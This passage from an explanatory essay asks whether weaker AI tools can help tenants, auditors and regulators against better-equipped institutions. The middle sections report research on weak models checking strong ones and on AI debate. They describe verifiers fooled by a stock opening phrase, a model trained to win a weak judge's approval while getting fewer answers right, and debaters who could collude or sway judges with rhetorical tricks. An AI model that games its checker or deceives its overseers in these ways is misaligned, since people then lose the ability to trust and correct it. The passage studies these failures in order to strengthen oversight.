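Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and when both agents knew each other's priorities, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%. The final price depended far more on the first price either agent named than on how much each cared about price.

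Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, also found that bargaining power had little effect on the prices models agreed. In their task, the seller of a house would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People given this task typically settled at $230,000. Shah and colleagues then varied how urgently each side needed a deal and how good its alternatives were. With GPT-4.1-nano on both sides, the median price was $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. With GPT-4o-mini, it was $225,000 in both cases. They conclude that better models don't bargain better, but they tested only four small OpenAI models, and the studies with a wider range of models contradict them.

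This weakness probably won't protect anyone for long. The models in both studies are well behind today's best models, and companies can train agents specifically to bargain. Bergemann and colleagues did this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and 14B. Training on examples of negotiation roughly doubled the models' share of the bargaining range, although they closed fewer deals. A second round of training, which rewarded good outcomes, brought the deal rate back up but reversed some of the increase in their share.

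Citizens' tools can use the same method, and one useful tactic requires no training. If the final price tends to follow the first offer, a tenant's tool can look up what tribunals have awarded in similar cases and name a low figure before the landlord's agent does.

### What a price limit prevents

A reserve price is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. An ordinary program can enforce it, however weak the model is. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) describes a purchasing system in which the language model proposes each move, and separate software checks the move and enforces a price cap before sending it to the seller.

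Suppose a landlord wants to keep $700 of a deposit for a stained carpet. The tenant would pay up to $400 to avoid going to a tribunal, and the landlord would privately settle for $200. The tenant's program therefore applies one rule to any price *p*:

$$\text{accept only if } p \le \$400$$

The bargaining range is $200. If the tenant's agent does as badly as Gemini 2.5 Flash did against o3, it keeps 11.6% of the range and the tenant pays $377. When o3 bargained with itself, the buyer kept 32.3%, and at that share the tenant would pay $335. Suppose that one time in ten, the weak agent also gives in completely and agrees to $500.

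The rule lowers the tenant's average cost from $389 to $379. The program blocks the $500 deals, and the tenant goes to the tribunal instead, which by assumption is as bad as paying $400. This saves $100 each time, but the rule doesn't change the $377 deals, because they are within the limit. The tenant is still $44 worse off on average than with an agent as good as the landlord's.

Capable models can also lose money while staying within a price limit. In a simulated business described by *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reminded a supplier that it had paid $103.11 a unit for a medicine last time, then agreed to pay $13.63 more a unit for 50 units, or about $680 more for the order. A limit set at the market reference price of $199.75 wouldn't have prevented the increase.

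The program should keep the tenant's real limit secret, even from the tenant's own agent. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, agents often revealed their budgets despite instructions not to unless necessary, and sellers then raised their demands towards that figure. Some buyers paid more than the list price. Agents with large budgets also bargained less, and the average discount differed by almost 9 percentage points between the most and least generous budgets. The tenant's agent needs only a target, say $250, while the program holds the $400 limit.

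A stricter limit can recover some of the remaining loss. Suppose the program refuses anything above $320. The tenant then pays at most $320 if the landlord agrees, and otherwise goes to a tribunal, which costs the tenant $400. On average, this beats always paying $377 as long as the landlord agrees more than 29% of the time. The landlord would still gain from settling at $320, but a strong agent might hold out in case the tenant relents. The tactic only works if the tenant is prepared to go to the tribunal.

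Software can also choose the offers. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) tested nine purpose-built bargaining programs and nine open-weight language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, in simulated negotiations over freight prices. An agent forfeited a negotiation if it made an offer outside its permitted range. The language models did significantly worse than the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none.

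No frontier model took part, and some of the programs failed badly when conditions changed. One had been trained only on isolated one-to-one negotiations, and the share of its negotiations that ended in a match fell from 62% to 16% when customers became scarce. Disputes over deposits also involve more than a price. But a small model could read the landlord's messages and explain the offers to the tenant while a tested program chose the numbers.

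### Do small losses add up, and who would notice?

Measured price losses range from 1–2% for buyers in *The Automated but Risky Game* to 12–13% in Project Deal. The second-hand goods in Project Deal have no standard price, which leaves more to bargain over and may explain part of the difference. Either loss is usually bearable on a single purchase.

Losses add up when the same person bargains repeatedly, and they compound when each deal starts from the last. If a tenant's weak agent agrees just once to 2% too much on a $1,500 monthly rent, the tenant overpays by $1,800 over five years. If the agent loses another 2% at every annual renewal, the rent is more than 10% too high by the fifth year and the tenant overpays by about $5,500 in total. The tenant could move out before then, but moving is expensive, and a landlord's agent may take that into account.

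These small losses add up for the company on the other side. If it settles 1,000 deposit disputes a year and gains $42 on each, as in the carpet example where the limit isn't breached, it earns an extra $42,000. Pattison and colleagues mention two proposed remedies for such unequal matches: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar capability. The second would be hard to use in housing, since tenants can't easily refuse to deal with the landlord who holds their deposit.

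An individual tenant is also badly placed to detect the loss. The price may look reasonable, and there is no second version of the same dispute to compare it with. Anthropic could measure the difference only because it sold the same items in several markets. An organization that handles many cases could do something similar by giving clients one of two agents at random. If the average difference between the agents is *δ* and settlements have a standard deviation of *σ*, the number of cases it needs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

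$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

To detect a difference of $42 between two agents when the standard deviation is $100, a tenants' union would need about 90 cases for each agent. A union might handle that many in a year, but a single tenant would never have enough. If the difference were only $10, the union would need 1,600 cases for each agent.

Independent testers could spare every union from running its own trial. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reports that shopping agents failed nearly half the time in tests by the payments company Visa. A test of bargaining would also have to record prices, because an agent can buy the right television and still pay too much. It would need to include the agents that large sellers use, which those sellers may not want to share with testers.

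Until such tests exist, an advice service can at least compare its clients' settlements with the limits those clients set. If most deposit disputes end a few dollars below the tenant's limit, the agent is probably giving away most of the bargaining range.

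## Can a weaker model check the work of a stronger one?

An overseer reviewing an agency's decisions doesn't have to bargain with anyone, unlike a tenant, who loses money if their bargaining agent is weak. The overseer has to check work, which is often much easier than producing it. If that is still true when a frontier model does the work, an auditor or advice charity could hold a powerful institution to account with a cheap tool.

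### Why checking can be easier

Someone can find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 10,403 by dividing it by each prime number in turn until the 26th, 101, works. Checking the answer, 101 × 103, takes one multiplication. Checking a finished sudoku needs none of the solver's skill, because the checker only has to confirm that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9.

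This advantage depends on the type of claim. A finished grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but not that there is only one. If a tool names a grant that a claimant qualifies for, an adviser can check this against the rules. It is much harder to check a claim that there are no other grants.

The clearest examples of a simple checker verifying difficult work come from mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author writes every step in a form that a small program can test against fixed logical rules. The program rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, however persuasive the argument sounds. Such programs don't need mathematical talent to check proofs that few people could have written. One example is Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof, announced in 1998, relied on long computer calculations,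 and after years of work the referees would say only that they were 99% certain it was right. Hales and a team then spent more than a decade rewriting it for two proof-checking systems similar to Lean, and finished in 2014.

People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they wanted proved. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. If the formal statement accidentally covered only exponents divisible by 4, the program would still accept a proof of it, but the proof would establish only a special case that Fermat himself proved in the 1600s. A reader would notice this mistake because the theorem fits on one line. The classification of finite simple groups, another theorem, is harder to check because it lists 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, and anyone who formalizes it has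 to check the definition of each one. The same is true of a benefits rule with many exceptions.

### Language models as checkers

Most official decisions come as ordinary text, which a proof checker can't process, so an overseer may use a language model to look for mistakes. Researchers call the model that writes an answer the generator and the one that checks it the verifier.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers without an answer key on 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Mistakes by stronger models were much harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared models on the same problems, so the difference wasn't due to strong models failing only at harder ones.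 Weak models often contradicted themselves or got simple arithmetic wrong, while strong ones were more likely to overlook something early on and then reason consistently from the mistake.

Verifiers also rejected correct answers, especially on hard problems. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, which loses the advantage of checking an answer over producing one. In the hard group, 39.1% of the correct answers that GPT-4o rejected involved a mistake in its own solution.

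A better verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's problem-solving ability. On easy problems, even small models recognized correct answers, and on the hardest, better models helped little. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the verifier also made less difference when the generator was strong, because both verifiers missed most of its errors. When a weak verifier does as well as a strong one, it may therefore be because both perform poorly.

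These models are old, but a test with stronger ones also found that small verifiers struggle to locate errors. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 verifiers on 200 proofs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians had spent more than 500 hours marking every step of the proofs. Each score below is the average of a verifier's accuracy on sound proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones, so a verifier that approves everything scores 50%.

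| Verifier | Judging the whole proof | Naming the first mistake, if any |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.9% | 46.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.0% | 49.4% |

The small open-weight model gpt-oss-20B came within six points of GPT-5 at judging whole proofs, even though much stronger models had written them. It was far worse at finding the mistake, which matters to an adviser who has to tell an agency what it got wrong. Weak verifiers failed mostly by approving nearly every step. An overseer who relied on one might conclude that an agency makes almost no errors.

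Some of the gap comes from how people use the verifier. When Pandit and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20B to judge every step and counted the first step it rejected as its answer, its score for finding the mistake rose from 46.1% to 66.4%. Longer reasoning also helped it judge individual steps, but a majority vote among up to 16 quick checks made almost no difference.

An overseer can also give the checker a narrower job. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a model can improve on an identical model's work because it can concentrate on one claim, look up the source, redo a calculation or investigate a point on which several attempts disagree. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes possible errors and another decides whether each is real. This works because errors are easier to confirm than to find. A small model may therefore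 be much more useful to a claimant who points it to a suspicious line in a decision letter.

None of these generators was trying to fool its verifier. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic verifiers, a single symbol or a stock opening phrase could raise the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepted to 80.6% for Llama 3 70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Larger models weren't reliably harder to fool. Using a large panel of models doesn't solve the problem either, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Nine frontier models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

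### Debate before a weaker judge

If errors are easier to confirm than to find, a weak checker could have a strong model look for them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two equally capable AI systems argue before a person, each trying to win. Its central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

If an agency's AI adds up 10,000 payments and gets the total wrong, a second AI can challenge it. The first AI must then give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to the disputed total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, so the challenger picks a half whose subtotal is wrong and the process repeats. After at most 14 rounds, they are arguing about a single payment, and the judge looks at the receipt. The judge has done at most 14 additions and read one document, while the challenger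 has done the harder work of finding the error.

Irving and colleagues generalize this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing they need. A judge with limited time who checks one AI's answer can settle problems in the class NP, such as sudoku. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger than NP and includes perfect play in many long games. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for a closely related class, the judge needs to inspect very little of the debate, an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. The payments example grows the same way, since doubling the list adds one round.

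These results assume perfect debaters and a judge who never gets the final, simple step wrong. The first experiments with modern language models were encouraging, but in a narrow setting. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Software confirmed whether the debaters' quotations were genuine.

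| Judge | No help | One adviser, right half the time | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was. However, the debaters' main advantage over the judges was that they could read the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic problems where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate still beat a lone adviser, but on the mathematics and logic problems it did little or no better than the judge answering alone.

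Later work by Elasky and colleagues helps explain when a critic helps a weaker judge. On programming problems and visual logic puzzles, one model proposed an answer, a second copy of it acted as the critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker model gave the verdict. The critic helped the judge in three of five pairings. In one of those three, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the puzzles and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, only 12.5%. Adding the critic still raised the judge's score by 14 points compared with hearing only from the proposer.

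Critics helped when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked their objections. Where debate failed, judges were more likely to repeat what the critic had written. gpt-oss-20B checked the answer in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but an overseer can test both conditions on old cases before relying on a critic. The overseer also needs only one critique per decision, because further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

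This makes a weak judge more useful, but it doesn't remove the need for a strong model. In the tests by Elasky and colleagues, the critic was as capable as the proposer. A charity that wanted the same help with an agency's decisions would have to rent a strong critic, even if a volunteer or small model gave the verdict.

People may be better judges than small models. The debates by Carro and colleagues helped people but misled Gemma 3 4B, and they had mixed effects on stronger AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. No way of combining AI judges produced a significant improvement, perhaps because they make many of the same mistakes.

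A judge may also become less reliable once the other side has practised against it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind trained a model to write mathematics solutions that a weaker judge would accept. As training went on, the judge accepted more of the solutions while fewer were correct. A critic trained alongside the model kept the judge reliable for much longer, but only with a word limit. Without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. An agency that could see which decision letters a watchdog's software flagged might learn to write letters that got past it, even without meaning to deceive anyone.

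### When debate breaks down

Debate depends on each side having an incentive to expose the other. If an agency supplied both its own AI and the critic, both could omit the same awkward fact, and the judge would never hear about it. Irving and colleagues warn that debaters could collude in this way if the rules reward both for appearing honest. They also expect debate to fail if one side is much stronger, because it could tell lies that the other can't refute. Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight becomes less reliable as the gap in capability grows.

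Withheld facts are a more common problem. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin stays hidden. Both debaters had the full text in the experiments with science-fiction stories, but in a dispute over benefits, the agency may have the whole file and the claimant only a decision letter. Even a brilliant critic working for the claimant could then miss a caseworker's record of a phone call that supports the claim, so a right to see the file would help more than a better critic.

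An overseer without a critic is like the judge with only one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in earlier experiments with people, many of the judge's errors happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An agency's summary of its own reasons could mislead an auditor in the same way, even if every sentence were true.

The judge may also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read debates between two AI systems about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or heavy emphasis on an early fact. These tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The experiment probably overstates the effect of ordinary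 rhetoric, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. But a frontier model may be able to find more effective tricks.

The judge's prior knowledge also matters. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which AI arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who were unsure of the answer. False claims were relatively less successful with people who were already confident of the truth. An experienced benefits adviser may therefore be a much better judge of a debate than a claimant who has never seen the rules.

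### What an overseer can recompute

Suppose an agency refuses someone food assistance because it puts their monthly income at $2,140, over the $2,000 limit, but their four weekly payslips show $495 each, or $1,980 in total. An ordinary program can find this error whether a clerk or a frontier model wrote the refusal. It can also check deadlines. If a claimant has 30 days from a letter dated 3 March, the last day is 2 April, however persuasively the agency argues for another date.

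A language model may still have to read the amounts and dates from the documents, a much smaller job than judging the whole decision. Somebody also has to confirm that the program applies the right rule, just as mathematicians must confirm a formal statement. That check is impossible if the agency keeps the rule secret, as Missouri does with its policy on unspent benefits.

A checker can't calculate the right answer when the rules leave room for discretion. If they excuse a missed interview for "good cause", two reasonable officials may disagree about whether a sick child qualifies. The checker can point out that the agency accepted the same excuse from other people, which is useful evidence of unfairness, but a more capable model can write a more convincing defence of either decision.

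Omitted records are even harder to catch, because the remaining file may be consistent. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that when researchers planted errors in chains of reasoning, both people and models found omissions harder to spot than contradictions or invented facts. A checklist can help. If every refusal should come with payslips, a notice and a record of the interview, a simple program can list the files where one is missing. But it won't flag a missing document that nobody knew to expect.

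Even a perfect checker can miss an agency's errors if the agency chooses which decisions to disclose. If an agency publishes 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions and picks only sound ones, the checker will correctly report no errors. If the overseer instead draws 1,000 at random and 5% of all the decisions are wrong, the sample will contain about 50 errors. Drawing the sample requires no AI, but the overseer needs the power to make the agency hand over the files.

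### What imperfect checking costs

Suppose an overseer does get all 10,000 decisions, and 5% are wrong. A checking model that catches 70% of the 500 errors and wrongly flags 10% of the 9,500 sound decisions would produce 1,300 flags, of which 350 are real errors and 950 are false alarms. If the agency switches to a stronger model whose errors are harder to catch, the checker might catch only 40% of them. It would then find 200 errors among 1,150 flags.

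The share of flags that are real errors is

$$\frac{ed}{ed + f(1-e)}$$

where *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *d* is the share of errors the checker catches and *f* is the share of sound decisions it flags. This comes to 27% with the original model and 17% with the stronger one.

A person has to sort the real errors from the false alarms. We assume that each review takes half an hour at $40 an hour, and that the reviewer is always right. The last column below shows the case where the stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, getting only 2% of decisions wrong.

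| | Original model, 5% wrong | Stronger model, 5% wrong | Stronger model, 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| Errors found | 350 | 200 | 80 |
| False alarms | 950 | 950 | 980 |
| Total flags | 1,300 | 1,150 | 1,060 |
| Errors missed | 150 | 300 | 120 |
| Cost of review | $26,000 | $23,000 | $21,200 |
| Cost per error found | $74 | $115 | $265 |

Even the weakened checker is worth using, because reviewing all 10,000 decisions by hand would cost $200,000, or $400 per error at the 5% error rate. Claimants also do better in the last column, where fewer mistakes get through than with the original model, although each mistake found costs more.

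The overseer can't tell from the number of flags which of these situations it is in. A fall from 1,300 flags to 1,150 might look like an improvement in the agency's work even though the number of missed errors has doubled. To find out, the overseer has to review some decisions that the checker passed. A random sample of 400 would contain about 7 errors with the original model and about 14 with the stronger model that gets 5% wrong. The comparison is rough, but it costs only $8,000 each time.

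False alarms account for most of the expense, so the overseer could have a second model examine each flag before a person does. If it dismissed 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the real errors, the 1,150 flags would fall to 370. Review would cost $7,400, or $41 for each of the 180 errors found, plus a small computing cost. This saving depends on the second model not making the same mistakes as the first.

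A checker's confidence scores can help decide which cases a person should review. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that, if a weaker checker's scores are accurate on average, the best policy is to accept answers with high scores, reject those with low scores and send the rest for a more thorough check. But if 5% of decisions are wrong, a checker could give every decision a 5% chance of being wrong and be accurate on average without showing which ones to review. An agency also shouldn't refuse a claim on a weaker checker's score alone, because a wrong refusal can do far more harm than an unnecessary review.

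Recomputation makes the overseer less dependent on any of these models. Suppose 300 of the 500 errors are in sums, dates and fixed eligibility rules, and a program that recomputes these finds all 300. The other 200 involve judgement, and the language model catches 40% of them. Together, the program and the model find 380 errors, more than the model found alone when it caught 70%.

A frontier checker might then be worth paying for on the judgement cases. If it restored detection to 70%, it would find 60 more errors. At an extra 50 cents a decision, it would add $5,000, or about $83 for each additional error found, plus $20 for the review. That is still much cheaper than searching by hand. But Zhou and colleagues found that a better checker often adds little when the model being checked is strong, so the overseer should first try both checkers on a few hundred decisions that people have already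 reviewed.

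## How have under-resourced overseers fared against better-equipped opponents before?

Tax officials, market regulators, volunteers who check politicians' expenses and people who defend computer networks all faced richer and faster opponents long before either side used a language model. In some cases they lacked good tools, but in others they mainly lacked records, staff or legal powers.

### Tax officials and large partnerships

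A partnership in the United States pays no income tax. Instead, its partners report its profits and losses on their own returns. Some partners are themselves partnerships, so a large partnership can have many tiers and hundreds of thousands of partners. In January 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) program that covers such businesses had 1,079 employees, about one for every 310 partnerships with at least $10 million in assets.

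The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the IRS. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026) reports that the number of these partnerships rose from 140,577 in tax year 2011 to 334,686 in 2023, while the share that the IRS audited fell from 2.7% to less than 0.1%. The number of audits fell from about 3,800 to fewer than 335. The 2023 audit rate may still rise slightly because the IRS generally has three years to examine a return, but the rate had already fallen to 0.1% for 2019.

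Changing the law didn't reverse this. The IRS once had to apply every correction to each partner's return. A 2015 act, which applies to tax years from 2018, lets it treat most partnerships as single taxpayers, although they can still choose to pass corrections on to their partners.

The IRS then built a machine-learning model to help pick which of the largest partnerships to audit. The model analyzed 282,884 returns for 2021, and the agency eventually selected 82. By the end of 2025 it had closed 36 of those cases, 33 of them with no change to the return. That is 92%, compared with 47% for all partnership audits for that year. The final rate will probably be lower, since audits that find nothing tend to finish first and 43 were still open. A no-change result may also mean either that the return was correct or that the auditors failed to find what was wrong with it.

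A much simpler check, which an ordinary program can do, is whether a partnership's balance sheet at the start of a year matches the one from the end of the year before, as it should. In October 2023 the IRS wrote to 483 partnerships with unexplained discrepancies. It got no reply from 163 and rejected the replies of another 182. It audited none of these 345, because two reviewers had read the replies one after the other, staff had more urgent work, and the three-year limit was approaching. A good language model might have sped up the second review, but people would still have had to do the audits.

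More staff helped the IRS audit more wealthy people. With new funding, the agency increased its audit and collection workforce from 20,098 to 27,217 in the year to September 2024. Audits of people reporting more than $400,000 rose from roughly 35,000 to 58,000, according to Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site. Congress later took back much of the money, and the workforce shrank to 17,517 by January 2026 (Journal of Accountancy, *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*). Audit revenue fell from $10.0 billion to $6.5 billion in a year, which CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025* attributes largely to the staff cuts.

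Those cuts look expensive. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. These figures include the extra tax people pay in later years because of the audit. NBER's *Comparative Returns on IRS Audits by Income Groups* puts the immediate revenue alone at a little over $2 per dollar spent for the average audit and more than $6 for audits of the top 0.1% of earners.

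The returns from auditing large partnerships are much less certain. TIGTA cites a study in which each dollar spent auditing complex partnerships returned $20. But *Tax Enforcement* (2023), from Congress's auditors at GAO, found that more than 80% of large-partnership audits for 2010 to 2018 changed nothing, and that the average adjustment in the rest was minus $264,000. There are so few of these audits that a handful of big cases could swing the average either way.

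Better tools might matter most for catching tax evasion by the richest people. Equitable Growth's *Doubling down on cuts to the IRS is bad* cites research showing that random audits underestimate evasion by this group, who use sophisticated methods. If the IRS hired more auditors but kept the same audit methods, it would presumably still miss some of this evasion.

### Regulators and high-speed traders

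On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell by more than 1,000 points and recovered within the hour. Authorities struggled to explain this "flash crash", according to WatersTechnology's *The Consolidated Audit Trail faces an uncertain fate*. Computers were trading at high speed across many exchanges, and regulators had to piece together what happened from separate records in different formats.

Twenty days later, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, proposed a single record of every order. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to design the record. It approved their plan in 2016, and they reported the record complete in July 2024, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Sherwood News' *The SEC's state-of-the-art market monitoring system is fully operational*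 attributes the 14 years between proposal and completion to hearings, consultations, negotiations with contractors and, above all, arguments within the industry over who would pay.

Whenever a broker or exchange receives, forwards, changes, cancels or carries out an order, it reports the event with an identifier. Software links the identifiers so a regulator can follow one order across every market it reached. The SEC could not have done this reliably in 2010, however good it was at analyzing data, because the old records often had no identifiers in common.

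Traders have some influence over the system's cost because it records every event they generate. The SEC planned for 14.6 trillion records a year and got 154 trillion in 2024. It had expected the system to cost $55.8 million a year, but the 2025 budget was over $248 million. Cost-cutting brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026) describes one of the cost-cutting measures, approved in March, under which the system no longer keeps old trades.

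A complete record doesn't show how much manipulation regulators catch with it. Regulators also planned for the system to collect customers' names, but that requirement was dropped because of privacy concerns, so a regulator who spots a suspicious pattern has to request the name from the broker. In November 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding the rule that created the record, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) says the SEC would take direct control of the record, so the aim isn't to abolish it.

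Regulators made another change within weeks of the crash. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. The pause works without anyone identifying who moved the price or why, so the regulator doesn't need to be as fast as the traders.

### Volunteers and public spending

Four staff at Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of its congress, had to check about 1,500 expense claims a day by hand, according to HackerNoon's *How an Artificial Intelligence Project Is Helping*. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 77 seconds for each claim.

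In 2016 volunteers launched Serenata de Amor, which runs entirely on open-source software and public data. Its program, Rosie, looks for suspicious claims, such as an improbably expensive meal or receipts from two cities too far apart to visit in a day. Rules like these need very little computing. If they flagged 1% of claims, the Chamber's four staff would have 15 claims to check each day and could spend about two hours on each.

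The volunteers could publish their findings, some of which Rosie posted on Twitter, but they couldn't make anyone repay the money. Dozorro, run by Transparency International Ukraine, puts more effort into following up. It uses records from Prozorro, the state's online procurement system. Suppliers and citizens report suspicious tenders, and watchdog groups take the complaints to the public body, state auditors or the police. Any such project should count repayments and corrected tenders, since a long list of suspicious cases may mean only that the rules are too strict or that nobody is acting on them.

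Rules also can't detect fraud if the data are false. *Exploring AI Capabilities in Participatory Budgeting within Smart Cities* (2025) reports that São Paulo's systems listed 89% of the projects residents had chosen as completed in 2024, while inspectors who visited the sites could confirm only 37%. If both figures cover the same projects, well over half of those listed as completed went unconfirmed. A frontier model reading the city's database would have made the same mistake as a spreadsheet, while a resident could have corrected it with photos taken on a phone.

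### Spam filters and software updates

Spammers are the clearest case of opponents that adapt. A spammer can reword a message as soon as a filter blocks it, so one person filtering alone would always be behind. Email providers deal with this by pooling reports from their users. Suppose a spammer writes to a million people and 1% of those who see the message report it. If the provider blocks the message after 50 reports, only about 5,000 people see it.

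This works less well if AI rewrites the message for every recipient, so filters also use features that are harder to change, such as the sender's server or the website a message links to. The hardest thing to change may be the bank that handles the spammer's payments. A spammer whose merchant account is closed can't undo the damage by rewording messages. Around 2010, computer scientists in California and Hungary bought goods advertised in spam and found that three banks handled the payments for 95% of the advertised goods they studied.

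Network defenders have a similar problem, and it has become worse recently. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers use free hacking software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The software works faster than people, searches more thoroughly and learns from failure instantly. Yet none of the weaknesses it exploited were new, and the NCSC said good practice could prevent "nearly everything" the agency had seen.

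That is encouraging for a council with no AI of its own, but it applies to what careful organizations could prevent, and many evidently weren't careful enough. The NCSC can also only describe attacks that somebody noticed. It says current tools are noisy and easy to detect but warns that future ones may not be, so good practice might not stop the attacks it hasn't seen.

Installing updates is a large part of good practice, and it is another form of pooling, because one company fixes a flaw and every customer gets the fix. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the agency's head as saying that big suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, with AI helping to find them. The council doesn't need a frontier model to install updates, but whoever finds the flaws may well need one.

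### What made up for weaker tools

| Remedy | Where it helped | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Brazilian expense claims, linked trading records | São Paulo's list of finished projects, which was wrong |
| Legal powers | Letters that exposed 345 unresolved tax returns | The IRS ran out of time to audit them |
| Pooling | Spam reports, software updates | Organizations that don't install the updates |
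| Changed rules | Automatic pauses in trading | Simpler partnership audits, with too few auditors |
| More staff | Audits of high earners | The gains faded when the money went |

The ratings are rough, but the successes all needed little human work for each new case. Once a filter recognizes spam, it can block the next million copies with almost no extra work, a trading pause triggers automatically, and an update closes a security hole on every machine that installs it. Flagging a suspicious partnership return, by contrast, only begins an audit that may take years. When each finding needs that much expert work, better detection mostly adds to the backlog of unexamined cases. AI that could do a good part of the audit itself would help more, but that is a much harder task than picking returns to audit.

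Pooling also lets each overseer benefit from cases others have already fought, much as Galanter hoped organizing would help people who rarely go to court.

### If the opponent adapts within hours

The IRS ran its selection model once for the 2021 returns, so it missed 2,204 qualifying returns filed after February 2023. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration warned that large partnerships could use this gap to evade a layer of review. A human tax adviser might take years to notice it, but an AI that compared the treatment of thousands of clients could find it much sooner and suggest filing later. Running the model more often helps, as does selecting some returns at random, which advisers can't learn to avoid.

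Tax returns and trades don't change once they are filed or made, which helps a slow overseer. An overseer whose model is seven months behind the one that prepared a return can check that return seven months later with an equally capable model. The IRS has time to do this, even with its policy of not starting an audit in the last year of its three-year limit. The lag matters much less when the law preserves the records and allows late corrections. Deleting old trade records therefore causes a loss that doesn't appear in the SEC's budget, because a future model might have found something in them.

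Waiting doesn't work against a live attack. If an organization takes *u* days to install an update and attackers take *a* days to turn the published fix into a working attack, it is exposed for

$$\max(0,\; u - a)$$

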